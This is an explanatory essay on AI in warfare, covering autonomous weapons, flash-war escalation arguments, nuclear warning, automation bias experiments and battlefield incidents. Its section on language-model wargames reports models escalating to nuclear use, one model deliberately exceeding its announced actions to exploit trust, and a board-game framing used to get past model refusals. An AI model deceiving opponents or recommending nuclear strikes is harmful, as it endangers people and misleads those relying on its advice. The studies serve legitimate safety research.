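# AI in military conflict: autonomous weapons, escalation and accelerated warfare

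## What autonomous weapons are and why they might speed up a war

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Line of Defence's *Report identifies need for controls on autonomous weapons* (2021) says that the Red Cross and SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, define it in almost the same words. Warships have carried defences that can fire by themselves since the 1980s, before the present interest in artificial intelligence. Since then armed forces have automated more of the work that comes before an attack, such as picking vehicles out of drone footage or ranking targets for a commander, and some have begun to let drones finish an attack alone. Critics fear that machines will kill people without a human decision, that fighting will escalate faster than leaders can follow, and that commanders will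 approve whatever a machine proposes. The fear about speed is the most theoretical of these and rests mostly on argument, because no war has yet escalated in this way.

### Who makes the decision

Specialists classify these weapons by the human's role in an attack. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, a person can stop an attack but does not have to approve it. With a human out of the loop, no person is involved after the weapon is activated.

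The US Navy's Aegis system, which connects a warship's radar to its missiles, can run in more than one of these ways. The crew can approve every launch themselves or, if missiles are coming in from several directions and there is no time to approve each shot, switch to an automatic mode and watch. Phalanx, a radar-directed gun that serves as a ship's last defence, normally works with the human on the loop. The crew turn it on and can turn it off, and while it is on, it tracks and fires at incoming missiles without further approval. The Israeli Harpy is more autonomous. It is a loitering munition, a drone that waits over an area and destroys a radar by crashing into it, and nobody approves the dive once it is in the air. A person chooses the area, the time and the kind of target, but not the specific radar. Much of the dispute over autonomous weapons is about whether that is enough human control.

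A decision-support system, unlike an autonomous weapon, is software that proposes targets or courses of action to people who make the formal decision. This formally keeps a human in the loop, but people are prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that this bias and short decision windows turn "on the loop" supervision into rubber-stamping. If so, whether a human is in, on or out of the loop describes how engineers designed a system but reveals little about who controls it.

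Weapons with some autonomy existed before the recent boom in AI. SIPRI's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017) sorted them into five families: air defence systems, active protection systems (which shoot down rockets aimed at a vehicle), robotic sentry guns, guided munitions and loitering weapons. Most of these guard a ship, a tank or a border, or fly to a target that a person has already picked, but loitering weapons search for targets. Loitering weapons have since spread, and *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue* (Watts and Bode, 2023) recorded the technical details of 24 models from around the world.

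### Why armed forces want it

An enemy can jam the radio link that a remotely piloted drone needs, but a drone that can complete its attack alone keeps working. Autonomous weapons can also react faster than people, which is close to a necessity for missile defence because a person cannot approve a dozen intercepts in the time available. Autonomy also makes it easier to field large numbers of cheap drones, since the supply of pilots limits the size of the fleet if each drone needs its own. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team behind the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that tens of thousands of drones fly over the front lines in Ukraine, but people steer most of them and the drones hardly cooperate. He said that ten thousand drones coordinating their own attacks would be a different kind of force.

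In August 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defence, announced the Pentagon's Replicator programme, which aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, largely to offset China's numbers in ships and missiles. By the deadline it had delivered hundreds. The Pentagon then handed the work to a new office, the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group. The best-known attempt to buy large numbers of cheap autonomous systems quickly thus ran into the ordinary problems of buying weapons, which is some evidence against the faster forecasts for their deployment.

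China's armed forces plan for what they call "intelligentized" warfare, the stage they expect to follow mechanised war and then networked war. The country's 2019 defence white paper placed it on the horizon. The doctrine puts as much weight on faster command decisions as on better drones, and Chinese scholars have written of a "battlefield singularity", the point at which combat outpaces human decision-making. (In treaty talks, meanwhile, China has backed a ban on a narrowly defined class of autonomous weapons.)

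Commentators often describe this as an AI arms race. Scharre and the political scientist Michael Horowitz called that label overblown in *AI and International Stability* (2021), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the Washington think tank where Scharre works. They said that AI is a general-purpose technology like the internal combustion engine, that military spending on it was modest, and that its adoption looked like the decades-long adoption of computers and networks. Their point about spending is the quickest to become dated, since Replicator came two years later.

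They still worry about a "race to the bottom" on safety, in which each state shortens its testing because it expects the other to deploy first. They add that if policymakers believe machines must take over, that belief could itself hasten the handover. The choice of words therefore matters a little, because an official who believes there is a race has a reason to skip tests, whether or not there is one.

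### The flash-war argument

Scharre argues in several works, at greatest length in *Army of None* (2018), that autonomous weapons could lead to a flash war, in which opposing automated systems react to each other and escalate a conflict faster than people can intervene. This would be inadvertent escalation, meaning that the conflict grows more violent although neither side intended it. The argument depends on four premises, each of which could be false even if the others are true.

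For autonomous weapons to speed up a war, the opposing systems must react faster than people. Competition is expected to bring this about even if no general wants it, because a side that keeps a person in each decision may lose the engagement. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defence, asked how the United States would respond if its rivals switched to "Terminators" whose decisions were worse but faster.

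Neither side can test its system against the other's. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), an earlier CNAS report, Scharre observed that competitors have no reason to share their algorithms and a good reason to hide them, because an enemy who can predict a machine's behaviour can exploit it. Scharre's *Army of None* gives an example of a problem that testing one system alone would miss. Two booksellers on Amazon let software price the same biology book. One program set its price at 0.9983 times the rival's, and the other at 1.270589 times, so each daily round raised the price by about 27 percent. The book reached $23,698,655.93 before anybody noticed. Undercutting a rival by a fraction of a percent is a sensible rule, and no test of that rule alone would have revealed a problem.

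A malfunction could set off autonomous weapons, and identical machines can all malfunction in the same way at once, whereas thousands of soldiers rarely make the same mistake in the same minute. The weapons could also respond to an ambiguous act with force while working as designed. Horowitz and Scharre give the example of an order to defend a territorial claim without starting a war. A human officer can interpret that order as events unfold, but a machine needs specific conditions for firing, which its owners have to write before they know the situation. Ambiguous acts are common in disputed areas. In 2013, for example, China flew a drone over islands that Japan also claims, Japan announced that it would shoot down such intruders, and China replied that this would be an act of war.

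Finally, the enemies must lack a shared way to stop. Here Scharre leans on the stock market.

On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones Industrial Average lost nearly 10 percent of its value within minutes. US regulators traced the start to a single automated order to sell 75,000 futures contracts. The selling program set its pace by trading volume and ignored price and time. High-frequency traders bought the contracts and resold them at once, which raised the volume and made the program sell faster. In one 14-second stretch, their algorithms passed 27,000 contracts around. Then an automatic safety at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted trading for five seconds, and the market recovered. Exchanges afterwards cancelled tens of thousands of the absurd trades, and regulators added more circuit breakers, rules that suspend trading when a price moves too far too fast. In war, as Scharre put it in the CNAS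 report, "there is no arbiter to call 'time out'", and losses such as a sunk ship cannot be reversed.

The analogy is good, but Scharre himself reports one weakness, which is that investigators still dispute what caused the crash. In 2015 US prosecutors charged a London trader with manipulating the same market, and researchers have pointed to several causes acting together. By all these accounts, automated trading made the fall worse. The crash is therefore decent evidence that fast algorithms can amplify a disturbance, but much weaker evidence that they can create one in a calm market.

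Consider a hypothetical escalation ladder, a ranked list of actions from protest to all-out nuclear war, with ten rungs. Each side's machines respond one rung above whatever they detect, so a sensor glitch too small to count as a rung triggers a response on rung 1. The two sides then reach all-out nuclear war in 20 seconds if each step takes 2 seconds, or in 100 minutes if each step takes 10 minutes.

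The rule causes the climb at either speed, but a slower climb gives somebody a chance to notice and pick up a telephone. The argument is weaker if both governments allow their machines to go no higher than rung 4. The automatic climb then stops after 8 seconds, and humans control the remaining six rungs. If each of those rungs involves a missile with a flight time of 20 minutes, the rest of the climb takes two hours, even if the humans follow the same rule as the machines.

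### Physics and politicians

Both of those brakes exist outside the toy model. When Scharre raised the flash crash with Bradford Tousley, then an office director at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, Tousley liked the comparison but did not share the worry. Even a hypersonic weapon that covers 700 miles in 20 minutes, he said, "takes 20 minutes; it doesn't take 20 milliseconds." Scharre has largely accepted this. He told 80,000 Hours that a missile exchange might last several hours and a ground invasion at least days, and that anything like large-scale machine-run war was perhaps 30 or 40 years away. He makes an exception for cyberspace, where nothing heavy has to move and an attack can take down a network in seconds.

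Leaders do not like to give away large decisions, which is a political check on automated escalation. Researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, made this objection in *Algorithmic Stability*. They complained that claims about flash wars were untested and rested on literature reviews, scenarios and illustrative games. They thought it unlikely that any senior leader would cede all decision-making to an algorithm in a crisis. They also argued that because wars are rare, a system that learns from past data will tend to treat war as improbable and read an ambiguous move as routine. That last argument applies to software that estimates an enemy's intentions, but not to a weapon programmed to fire on whatever crosses a line, because such a weapon does not estimate the odds of war.

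The Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 offers some support for keeping the decision to attack open until the last moment. President Kennedy's advisers agreed that if the Soviets shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba, the United States would attack. When a missile did bring one down, they changed their minds because it might have been an accident, as Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, later recalled. Scharre concludes that a machine given the earlier instruction would have attacked.

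Even when leaders keep the major decisions for themselves, the results of smaller decisions can put them under pressure. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) describes how a government that expects to lose a conventional battle very quickly may fear that it will have no time for a reasoned choice about nuclear weapons. It may then adopt riskier arrangements beforehand, such as launching on warning of an attack or giving local commanders permission to fire. Time pressure also makes snap judgements more likely. Horowitz also gives a counter-argument. War plans involving nuclear weapons already assume that things have gone badly and that time is short, so a fast defeat would not necessarily undermine deterrence. He is more concerned about cases where nuclear and conventional forces share command networks, because a purely conventional attack can then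 put nuclear forces at risk.

So the strong version of the flash war, in which peace turns to catastrophe in seconds, looks implausible outside cyberspace. Neither brake rules out a weaker version. Machines could carry out the first steps of escalation before anyone has understood the first incident, leaving a president with a burning ship, a dead crew and an enemy who has suffered the same and blames him for it. Whether he would then escalate further depends on people and can't be predicted from the speed of the machines.

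### Nuclear warning and hidden launchers

Minutes already matter in decisions about nuclear weapons. On 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, was supposed to pass the warning to his superiors. But he distrusted the new system, thought a first strike with five missiles made no sense, and learned that ground radars had detected nothing. He put the odds that the warning was real at about even and reported a malfunction. He was right, because the satellites had picked up sunlight reflecting off clouds.

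The case bears on AI only indirectly. The Soviet system used no machine learning, and nobody knows what Petrov's superiors would have done with a report of an attack. But it does show a person using knowledge the system didn't have, namely that the equipment was new and that the attack made no strategic sense. Horowitz sees two ways a military could lose that human judgment. If it trusted its warning software, it might remove the officer altogether, or it might keep him and find that automation bias had made him too trusting of the software to catch its errors. Developers would also have to train the software on simulations, because there is no large record of real nuclear attacks, and nobody could check its accuracy against a real one.

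However, better software could give leaders more time to think by recognising a launch sooner or comparing more sensors before raising an alarm. Scharre suggested to 80,000 Hours that an AI be given all the data and asked to argue that the warning is false, which seems the most sensible use anyone has proposed. It could argue, for example, that someone had loaded a training tape or that a neighbour had launched a research rocket. Errors by such a system would tend to delay a response, though delay also carries risks when real missiles are in the air.

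Governments have shown less interest in fully automating nuclear launch than films suggest. *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018), a RAND Corporation paper, recounts that Soviet leaders considered a fully automatic retaliation system because they feared a strike that would kill them before they could respond. They apparently rejected it in favor of a system called Perimetr, which would pass launch authority to commanders in the field and still required a human to act. Accounts of how Perimetr worked differ. In November 2024, presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons, and Britain and France have made similar statements. These promises are very hard to verify because the evidence would be in software that no nuclear power will show to another.

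AI could threaten hidden nuclear launchers even without automated weapons. Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to hit back after absorbing an attack, and states protect it by hiding missiles on submarines and trucks. AI could sift satellite images, drone footage and undersea sensor data to find them. A state that thinks its missiles are about to be found has a reason to use them early in a crisis.

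In 2017, Geist and Lohn asked a workshop of AI and nuclear specialists whether AI could make a disarming strike possible. One group, mostly nuclear experts, concluded that it could. Another, which included a leading specialist on fooling neural networks with fake data, answered that states would fool the tracking systems. Horowitz sees more practical obstacles. An attacker would have to follow every truck across a large country at once and strike before any of them moved, and tracking submarines would take a vast number of sensors with better batteries and electronics than exist. Scharre considers a successful disarming strike extremely unlikely.

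Geist and Lohn reply that the other side only has to believe in the capability, a point that holds even if the technical objections are correct. They even suggest that a tracking system that nearly works could be more dangerous than one that works. Russia's response to American technology is consistent with this. It has developed a nuclear-armed undersea drone and gone back to large missiles in fixed silos, which it might have to launch early to avoid losing them. Scharre thinks China's nuclear build-up is partly a similar reaction. Both interpretations infer motives from the outside, and American missile defences would explain some of this behaviour even without AI.

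Horowitz concludes that states are more likely to take dangerous risks with AI when they are less confident that they could retaliate after a nuclear attack. He acknowledges that there is no empirical evidence to decide between the hopeful and fearful accounts. If he is right, better tracking could both tempt the stronger side to attack and push the weaker side towards the automation that everyone says they want to avoid.

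### Swarms as weapons of mass destruction

Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University, named autonomous drones as the obvious example of an AI-enabled weapon of mass destruction in *AI and the Role of Confidence Building Measures*, a discussion recorded in 2021. The reasoning is that killing thousands of people with rifles takes a great many willing soldiers, while a few people could release thousands of drones that choose their own victims. The objections are mostly practical. One drone may be cheap, but thousands of them with explosives, batteries and spares are expensive, and somebody has to store them, move them within range and launch them close together without being noticed, none of which is needed to destroy a city with a nuclear warhead. Small drones also fly slowly and carry little, so walls, nets, guns and interceptor drones all reduce the number of deaths, although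 jamming helps less against a drone that needs no radio link. These problems are much harder for a terrorist group than for a state with factories and an army, but a state that wants to kill a city's population has had faster ways to do it since 1945. The claim is strongest when a government wants to kill selected people without destroying buildings, and those people have no defences and nowhere to shelter.

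## Experiments with human players and language models

Researchers study escalation by inventing crises and observing how people or language models handle them, because they cannot test theories of it by starting real wars. The designers choose the rules, the goals and often the enemy's moves, and those choices can determine the result. This makes it hard to tell how much of the players' behavior is due to the design of the game.

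### Games with human players

RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) describes a wargame in which players commanded autonomous systems in a conventional conflict. Players could change how much their systems did without human involvement, and they used those settings to show resolve. A commander who hands the firing decision to a machine can no longer back down, which makes the threat more believable, but also gives up the chance to notice a mistake. In the game, the speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. RAND also expects machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate.

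This is a small-scale example of the flash-war mechanism, and it happened even though the human players had every opportunity to be careful. But RAND rightly called the work exploratory, because one game can only show that such escalation is possible. The game had no comparison group that faced the same crisis without the machines, so the players might have escalated anyway. People who know they are in a game about autonomous weapons may also use them more eagerly than they would in a real crisis.

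The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), which complained that nobody had tested the claims about flash wars, ran two games of its own in early 2023 as a randomised trial. The 29 players each had at least ten years of experience in national security. They led Green State, whose ally had a maritime dispute with a nuclear-armed rival, Purple State. The organisers had scripted Purple's moves to become more violent whatever Green did. One group received an estimate of Purple's AI capabilities, while the other knew that Purple had AI but not how far its leaders and forces relied on it.

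The difference had no observable effect on strategy. In the first round, players in both groups picked three responses from a menu of 24, and most mixed diplomacy, intelligence, economic pressure and military moves. The groups also gave similar estimates of the risk of nuclear escalation. They differed significantly only in the last round, after Purple had struck airfields, satellites and early-warning radars. Players who didn't know what Purple's AI could do chose a stronger conventional response, and some argued for "escalating to de-escalate".

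The results are weaker evidence than CSIS claims against the view that AI is inherently escalatory. Both groups faced a rival with AI, and the trial varied only what the players knew about it. The players chose responses from a menu and never had weapons that fired by themselves. Purple's moves were fixed in advance, so no escalation spiral could develop. The trial did not test machine speed, so it does not contradict the RAND game. With 29 players, it could also have missed a small or moderate effect. It did find that players responded more forcefully when they knew less about the rival's AI. If a bigger trial confirms this, it would be evidence against the hope that secrecy about algorithms is harmless.

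### Accepting the machine's answer

Human supervision of a machine is a safeguard only if the supervisor sometimes overrules it. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested whether people do this in an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had ten seconds or less to decide from the shape of the wings and tail whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or the enemy's. A supposed team member then recommended an answer, and participants could change theirs. The survey described the team member as either an AI or a human analyst, and as either thoroughly tested or still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random.

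People changed their answer 23 percent of the time. When the advice came from an AI, the rate depended on how much they knew about AI and how often they had used it. It was 20 percent for people with the least background, 25 percent for those with a little more, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge are the most overconfident. The pattern is plausible, but the differences are modest. Because some of the advice was correct, switching was not always a sign of automation bias.

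In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. The cadets switched less often, 14 percent of the time against 23 percent. They were nearly twice as likely to switch when the helper was described as extensively tested, while this made hardly any difference to the public. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against a guide, the public followed wrong advice from the AI in 9 percent of trials, and the cadets did so less often.

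Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education helps, though they say they cannot prove it. Their data also fit a simpler explanation, that the cadets were better at the task and so had less reason to rely on help. In the practice rounds, the cadets identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly, while the public identified 52 percent, barely better than chance. The cadets also took the survey three years after the public did, and they are students who have not yet commanded anyone.

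A helper that is wrong half the time is also unlike the software an army would buy. Earlier research that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people make more such errors when a machine is consistently accurate. An officer whose software has been right for six months may therefore be easier to mislead than either group in these surveys.

### Language models as national leaders

Since 2024, researchers have also had language models, the systems behind chatbots, play the role of leader. Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues (2024) had five models run simulated countries for 14 days and found that all five were prone to sudden escalation, in rare cases to nuclear use. Max Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. They found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts and that small changes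 to the scenario affected the models' choices. Both studies used models now long out of date.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers that resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The models played 21 games against each other and against copies of themselves, totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's move. Each then announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Neither saw the other's choice until both had moved.

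The actions came from an escalation ladder with 30 rungs. Payne scored them from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population, but the models saw only descriptions in words. He also built in accidents, so that whenever a model chose an action at the nuclear level, the program had a 5 to 15 percent chance of moving it up by one to three rungs. Only the side that had the accident knew the escalation was unintended.

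Claude reached the level that Payne labels tactical nuclear use in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. The ladder included eight kinds of concession, from a symbolic gesture to surrender, but no model ever chose one. The mildest action any model took was to return its forces to where they had started. Threats rarely worked. After a nuclear-level action, the opponent de-escalated only a quarter of the time.

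Payne separated announcements from actions, which let him measure bluffing. On the low rungs, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84 percent of the time. On the middle rungs, which run from a demonstration explosion to a limited nuclear strike, it went further than it had announced in 70 percent of cases. Payne reads this as a deliberate strategy of building trust and then exploiting it. Some of the models' written reasoning supports this reading, but he concedes that nobody can be sure such reasoning causes the choice that follows it.

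GPT-5.2 changed most strikingly when games had a deadline. In games without one, its median peak on the ladder was 175, which means moving tactical nuclear weapons forward, and it lost every game against the other two models. In games with a deadline, its median peak was 900, between a threat to destroy cities and a final warning, and it won six out of eight. Payne concludes that a model that looks restrained in one setting may be dangerous in another. However, the games with deadlines also had different and more alarming stories. One prompt included a warning that the side that hesitated would face "total annihilation". Some of the increase may come from the stories rather than the deadlines, and Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the two effects.

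GPT-5.2 twice ended up in all-out nuclear war without choosing it, while Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 had picked a final warning in one game and a series of tactical nuclear strikes in the other, and the accident rule moved both choices to the top of the escalation ladder. An accident of one to three rungs could lead to all-out war only because GPT-5.2 had already climbed almost to the top. These two games are the closest that the language-model studies come to inadvertent escalation.

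The rules explain part of this behaviour. In each turn, the side that chose the higher rung generally gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game outright. The rules did not reward ending the crisis peacefully. A player that wanted to win therefore had little reason to make a concession, so the eight unused options are weaker evidence about the models than they seem.

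Other writers often cite Payne for tactical nuclear use in 95 percent of games, but he reports that figure for two different measures. In his main results, it is the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, such as announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. In his later discussion of the nuclear taboo, it is the share with at least some tactical use. Both can be true, because a game counts if either side reaches tactical use, while the figures of 64 to 86 percent count each model separately. But Payne counts every action from a tactical strike upwards as use, and two of the higher actions are only threats, including the threat to destroy cities at which Claude usually stopped. The share of games in which somebody fired a nuclear weapon could therefore be lower than 95 percent.

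### Where the escalation comes from

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore, an American national laboratory, expected their AI players to escalate too. They first gave two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, a long-running border dispute and let the models set their own aims. The models staged nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson then gave Red new tactical nuclear weapons, and the models again avoided war, this time without demonstrations. Finally, they told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the models used nuclear weapons.

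League and Dawson suspect that the goals of a game produce the escalation, but they had only three test cases with a few runs each, which they say is too few to settle the question. Their design also differed from Payne's in two ways, since their models began without set goals and wrote their moves freely instead of picking from a menu. The third test changed the goal, which makes the goal the more likely cause, but nobody has yet varied the two separately. League and Dawson propose doing so with a single model and a few hundred runs, and the experiment is small enough that someone should run it.

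There are two rival explanations. Payne puts more weight on the models themselves, and suspects that GPT-5.2's restraint came from training in which human raters rewarded harmless answers. In an essay that League and Dawson discuss, Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie blame the text from which models learn, which contains much more about coercion and deterrence than about backing down.

The game alone cannot explain the escalation, because models behaved differently under the same rules. In one of Payne's scenarios, about a test of alliances, GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself for 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. In the same scenario, Claude and Gemini had within 16 turns escalated to threatening to destroy cities.

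GPT-5.2 showed no such restraint in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), which tested nine models as advisers to a country deciding whether to launch nuclear weapons at a rival that had none and could not retaliate. The prompt presented the decision as a board game because some models refuse to answer direct questions about nuclear use. Launching guaranteed victory, and GPT-5.2 recommended it in at least 93 percent of runs in every version, even when its side was already winning. The model's behavior changed so much between games that it is hard to call it generally pacifist or hawkish.

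Touchent's main finding is that some models recommended launching less often in Japanese than in English. When its side was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 40 percent of English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. When the two sides were level, the rate was 93 percent in English and 17 percent in Japanese. Two other Claude models and Gemini Pro 3.1 also became more restrained in Japanese, but the remaining five models recommended launching in most runs whatever the language. In a further test, Touchent kept the prompt in English and changed only the language in which Claude had to reason. Claude recommended a launch in 93 percent of runs when reasoning in English and 37 percent when reasoning in Japanese.

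The explanation based on training text has some support. Japanese has a set of related words for people and things that the atomic bombs irradiated, including pianos and streetcars, and Claude's reasoning in Japanese often mentioned moral costs that the prompt had left out. Touchent could not inspect the training data, so the link is a guess. League and Dawson noticed a less subtle sign of the influence of training text in a set of Napoleonic games, where France invaded Russia in 1812 regardless of what had happened before.

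Instructions can also push a model towards restraint. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reran part of Rivera's game with a small model that had little safety training. They asked it to write down some thoughts about de-escalation before each move, which cut its average escalation score by 57 percent. Reducing the randomness of its answers cut the score by up to 48 percent. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. The prompt's effect is useful but not very surprising, because a model that has just written about de-escalation is likely to de-escalate. They also did not measure whether the simulated countries achieved their other goals, and the prompt might be a drawback for a country that needs to make a credible threat.

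The studies suggest that escalation has more than one cause. A game's rules and goals can produce or remove it, and models differ in how readily they respond to them. The effect of the training text is the least certain.

### The same question five times

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested language models with a questionnaire instead of a game. A questionnaire can change one thing at a time, whereas a game mixes many influences together. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, of which 76 were about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The researchers varied the country the model was advising and added alarming sentences to some prompts. They ran every version five times on each of eight models, which produced about 380,000 answers.

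In the escalation scenarios, the models could recommend doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear weapons. They recommended a nuclear option in 8 to 23 percent of answers, depending on the model. Nearly all of these were threats. Each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of its answers, and Claude never did.

That looks far more peaceful than Payne's results, partly because the two are measured in different units. His games lasted about 16 turns on average. If turns were independent, a model with a 2 percent chance of using a nuclear weapon on each turn would use one in about 28 percent of such games. The length of his games therefore explains part of the gap. Payne also counted some threats as use, which may explain a little more. The rest probably arises because his games have an opponent that fights back and a score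 that rewards the higher rung on the escalation ladder.

The models often answered the same prompt differently from one run to the next. All five runs gave the same answer to only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. For 24 percent of the prompts, the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked only once would not know that asking again might produce the opposite advice. Consistency does not guarantee caution, because Gemini was the most consistent model and also chose nuclear use most often.

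The country a model advised affected its choice of nuclear options more than the alarming sentences did. Models chose nuclear options in 31 percent of answers when they advised North Korea and 10 percent when they advised the United States. The added sentences raised the rate by at most 8 percentage points. Jensen and colleagues decline to call this difference between countries bias, since some countries do threaten early nuclear use. Restraint in one area did not carry over to others. Claude was among the least forceful models in a crisis, but it refused to cooperate on arms control more often than most.

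Jensen and colleagues did not put the scenarios to people, so nobody knows whether human experts would threaten nuclear force more or less often than the models. Developers have released stronger models since these tests, so the exact rates may already be out of date. A larger limitation is that none of these studies, with people or with models, observed a real command staff. A staff can ask a model to explain its advice, compare that advice with other reports and reject it, but a tired and hurried staff can also accept the first answer.

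## What weapons and targeting systems have done in war

Evidence from wars covers crews and staffs under real pressure, but it is uneven because armed forces investigate their own mistakes and decide how much to publish. The best-documented cases are accidents with air defences, where investigators had recordings and could question the operators.

### Two allied aircraft and an airliner

Patriot is an American ground-based system that shoots down aircraft and missiles. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen.

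On 23 March a British Tornado was flying back to its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's computer compared its flight path with stored criteria and classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew checked for the coded radio reply that identifies a friendly aircraft and received none. Part of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had no direct link to a headquarters with more information. They thought a missile was heading for them, had about a minute to decide, and fired.

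In 2004, the British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry blamed a chain of failures. The criteria for recognising an anti-radiation missile covered threats worldwide and were much too broad for Iraq. The Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed, and the battery had not loaded the codes for a second identification mode. The battery's crew had learned to react quickly and trust the system. The board thought that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

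According to Scharre's *Army of None*, a Patriot battery's screen on 2 April showed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because several Patriot radars were interfering with one another. The battery was in automatic mode, but its launchers were on standby and could not fire. An officer ordered the crew to ready the launchers, intending only to prepare. The system immediately launched two missiles, which hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

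The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, published a summary of its review in January 2005. The Board criticised the friend-or-foe equipment, the poor links between batteries and other radars, and an operating philosophy in which the system was largely automatic and operators trusted its software. That philosophy suits a heavy missile attack, but in 2003 Iraq made nine ballistic missile attacks while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. Mistaking even one sortie in 10,000 for a missile would have endangered about four friendly aircraft.

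The board wanted operators to have more involvement and control. That might have saved White, because the soldiers who shot him down did not know they had given the last order needed to fire. It would have done less for the Tornado, because a person did approve that shot, but the Patriot crew lacked information. John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for decades, argued in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that automation leaves operators watching a usually reliable machine for a rare mistake, which people do badly. He thought the army gave its crews too little training for this task.

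On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf while fighting Iranian gunboats, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's Aegis system recorded that the aircraft was climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but crew members told the captain that it was a military F-14 descending towards them. The US Navy's investigation relied on those recordings, so the evidence about the system's performance is strong. The investigation attributed the error largely to stress and to the crew fitting the data to the attack they expected. The equipment also contributed a little, because the large screens did not show altitude and an operator had to compare successive readings on a small display to see whether an aircraft was climbing.

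The crew that shot down the Tornado trusted incorrect information from their equipment, while the crew of the Vincennes misread correct information from theirs. Training people to distrust their equipment would help in the first situation but do harm in the second.

### Drones that finish the attack

A March 2021 report by the UN panel of experts monitoring the arms embargo on Libya is good evidence that the Kargu-2, a small Turkish loitering munition, was in the country, but weak evidence about who chose its targets. Many articles have relied on this report to name Libya as the place where an autonomous weapon first killed someone. The report describes forces retreating in 2020 under attack from drones and from "lethal autonomous weapons systems" such as the Kargu-2, and says these weapons were programmed to attack without a data link to an operator. The panel did not say that a Kargu-2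 had attacked anyone in that mode, identify a victim, or explain how it knew about the programming. The manufacturer said that an operator has to approve an attack.

Far more is known about Ukraine. Most attack drones there carry a camera and a radio, and a pilot steers by the video. Jammers break the connection, often close to the target, and hills or buildings can block the signal when the drone dives. Engineers responded by adding a small onboard computer. The pilot flies the drone towards a vehicle and marks it on the screen, and the computer tracks that part of the image and steers the drone into it, even if the radio connection is lost. A person still selects the target, so the drone is more like a homing missile and is not an autonomous weapon system as defined above.

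Kateryna Bondar of CSIS, in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), reported that such guidance raises the share of drones that hit from 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. A unit would then need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. The figures are plausible, but they come from people who make and use the equipment, and nobody has published a controlled trial. A skilled pilot with a clear signal would gain much less than a novice facing a jammer.

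Ukraine bought few AI-enabled drones at first. Bondar estimated that it bought about 10,000 in 2024, when it made around two million drones of all kinds. In July 2025 Auterion said that it would deliver 33,000 guidance kits by the end of the year, enough for fewer than one in a hundred of the roughly 4.5 million small attack drones Ukraine planned to buy that year. Other firms sell similar modules and there is no public count of how many have flown, so the true share could be a good deal higher. Drones that trail a fibre-optic cable offer another way around jamming, and a pilot controls them to the end.

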